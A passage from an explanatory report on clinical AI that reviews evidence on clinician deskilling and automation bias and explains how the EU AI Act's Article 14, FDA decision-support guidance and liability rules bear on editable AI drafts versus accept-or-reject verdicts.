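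Other details of the results add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the doctors had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The decline without AI was concentrated among a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

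Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. The researchers' explanation is closer to a change of habit, in which doctors used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the effect might reverse quickly. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points to a reassuring sign in another study of such software, by Okumura and colleagues.

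Polyp marks are a kind of verdict, so the study does not show whether clinicians who edit drafts become worse at writing notes or at deciding what belongs in them. A hospital can look for either effect in its readings without AI, but reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations in each period. A department that handles 10,000 cases a year and hides the AI's output in 5% of them would collect only 500 such readings in that time.

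### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the provision on human oversight, requires a design that people can effectively oversee. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation;
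- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system.

These rules will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The original date was a year earlier, but the EU amended the Act in 2026. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the rules cover AI devices that need an outside body's assessment under medical device law, as most do. If a system is already on the market by that date, the rules apply only if its design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The same article notes separate treatment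 for systems intended for public authorities, so a public hospital should ask its vendor which rule applies.

The requirements may also change before they take effect. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that, by August 2027, the Commission must specify which parts of the Act can be replaced by medical device law that already gives equal or better protection.

Both designs can easily meet the requirement that clinicians be able to override the output. Awareness of automation bias is harder to turn into safer decisions, since wrong advice still misled the physicians in Qazi's study despite their training in AI. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. Technical standards could define effective oversight in practice, but most were still in development in October 2026.

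Article 14 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ought to include signing a draft without reading it, but a vendor following the usability standard might not test for it.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift. The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also softened a duty that covers hospitals by replacing the obligation to ensure that staff understand AI with an obligation to take measures that support their understanding.

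Article 14 may not cover some drafting software. If a vendor sells a tool only for writing up visits and it does not count as a medical device, the rules for devices do not apply to it, even though a clinician using it could still fail to notice that the draft omits the patient's penicillin allergy.

### What the American guidance asks

American law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, explains the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must also support a clinician's decision without replacing or directing her judgement, and let her independently review the basis of its recommendations so that she does not rely primarily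 on them.

The FDA recommends that, to meet the last condition, the software or its labelling state who should use it and for which patients, what information it needs, and how its developers built and validated it. The output should also identify relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the data. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review and automation bias increases under pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

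The table applies the guidance to products like those described earlier.

| What the software does | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels an effusion on a radiograph | Device | It analyses an image |
| Drafts a report from the radiograph | Device | It analyses an image |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from the radiologist's own findings | No intention to enforce device rules, if it meets the other conditions | She made the findings, and she revises and finalises the text |
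| Warns about a drug interaction | Not a device, if the prescriber can review the basis | It uses medical information |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |

Software that reads the image is a device whether it produces a draft or a verdict. If it works only from information in the record, it can avoid regulation with either output.

Clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation may not do so, as Biro's simulation showed. A stated basis is also little help with an omission, since the software gives no basis for a recommendation it did not make. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the condition. A hospital buying an exempt product should ask for such tests, with deliberately planted errors, because the agency will not have reviewed the product before sale.

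### Who answers for a missed error

Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance determines who compensates a patient after a missed error. Courts commonly ask whether the clinician and the hospital took reasonable care, and the answer can vary with the country and the facts. Editable drafts and accept-or-reject verdicts leave different evidence about whether that care was reasonable.

In the invented case, a radiologist who signs the draft puts her name to the statement "No pneumothorax". The fact that the AI wrote it would probably be a weak defense, since the hospital relied on her to check it, and weaker still if the log shows that she signed after six seconds. But the log could also count against the hospital if managers changed neither the design nor the workload after learning from audits that clinicians missed most such errors.

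When a clinician rejects a correct verdict, the record shows that the software identified the disease and that she rejected the finding. In hindsight, this can look like carelessness, even if she rightly rejected several similar flags that week. Audit results would put the decision in context. In department A, for example, clinicians who never rejected a flag would have accepted all 150 false positives.

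Fear of that record may also lead to unnecessary tests, as Bernstein's experiment with deleted AI results suggested. Deleting the AI's output would ease that fear but make audits impossible. A hospital could instead keep the output and, when a clinician overrides a serious finding, ask for a short reason such as "no fluid at the left base". The reason documents the clinician's judgement for an auditor or a court. Because giving a reason makes disagreement more work, the hospital should ask for one only where a wrong override could do serious harm.
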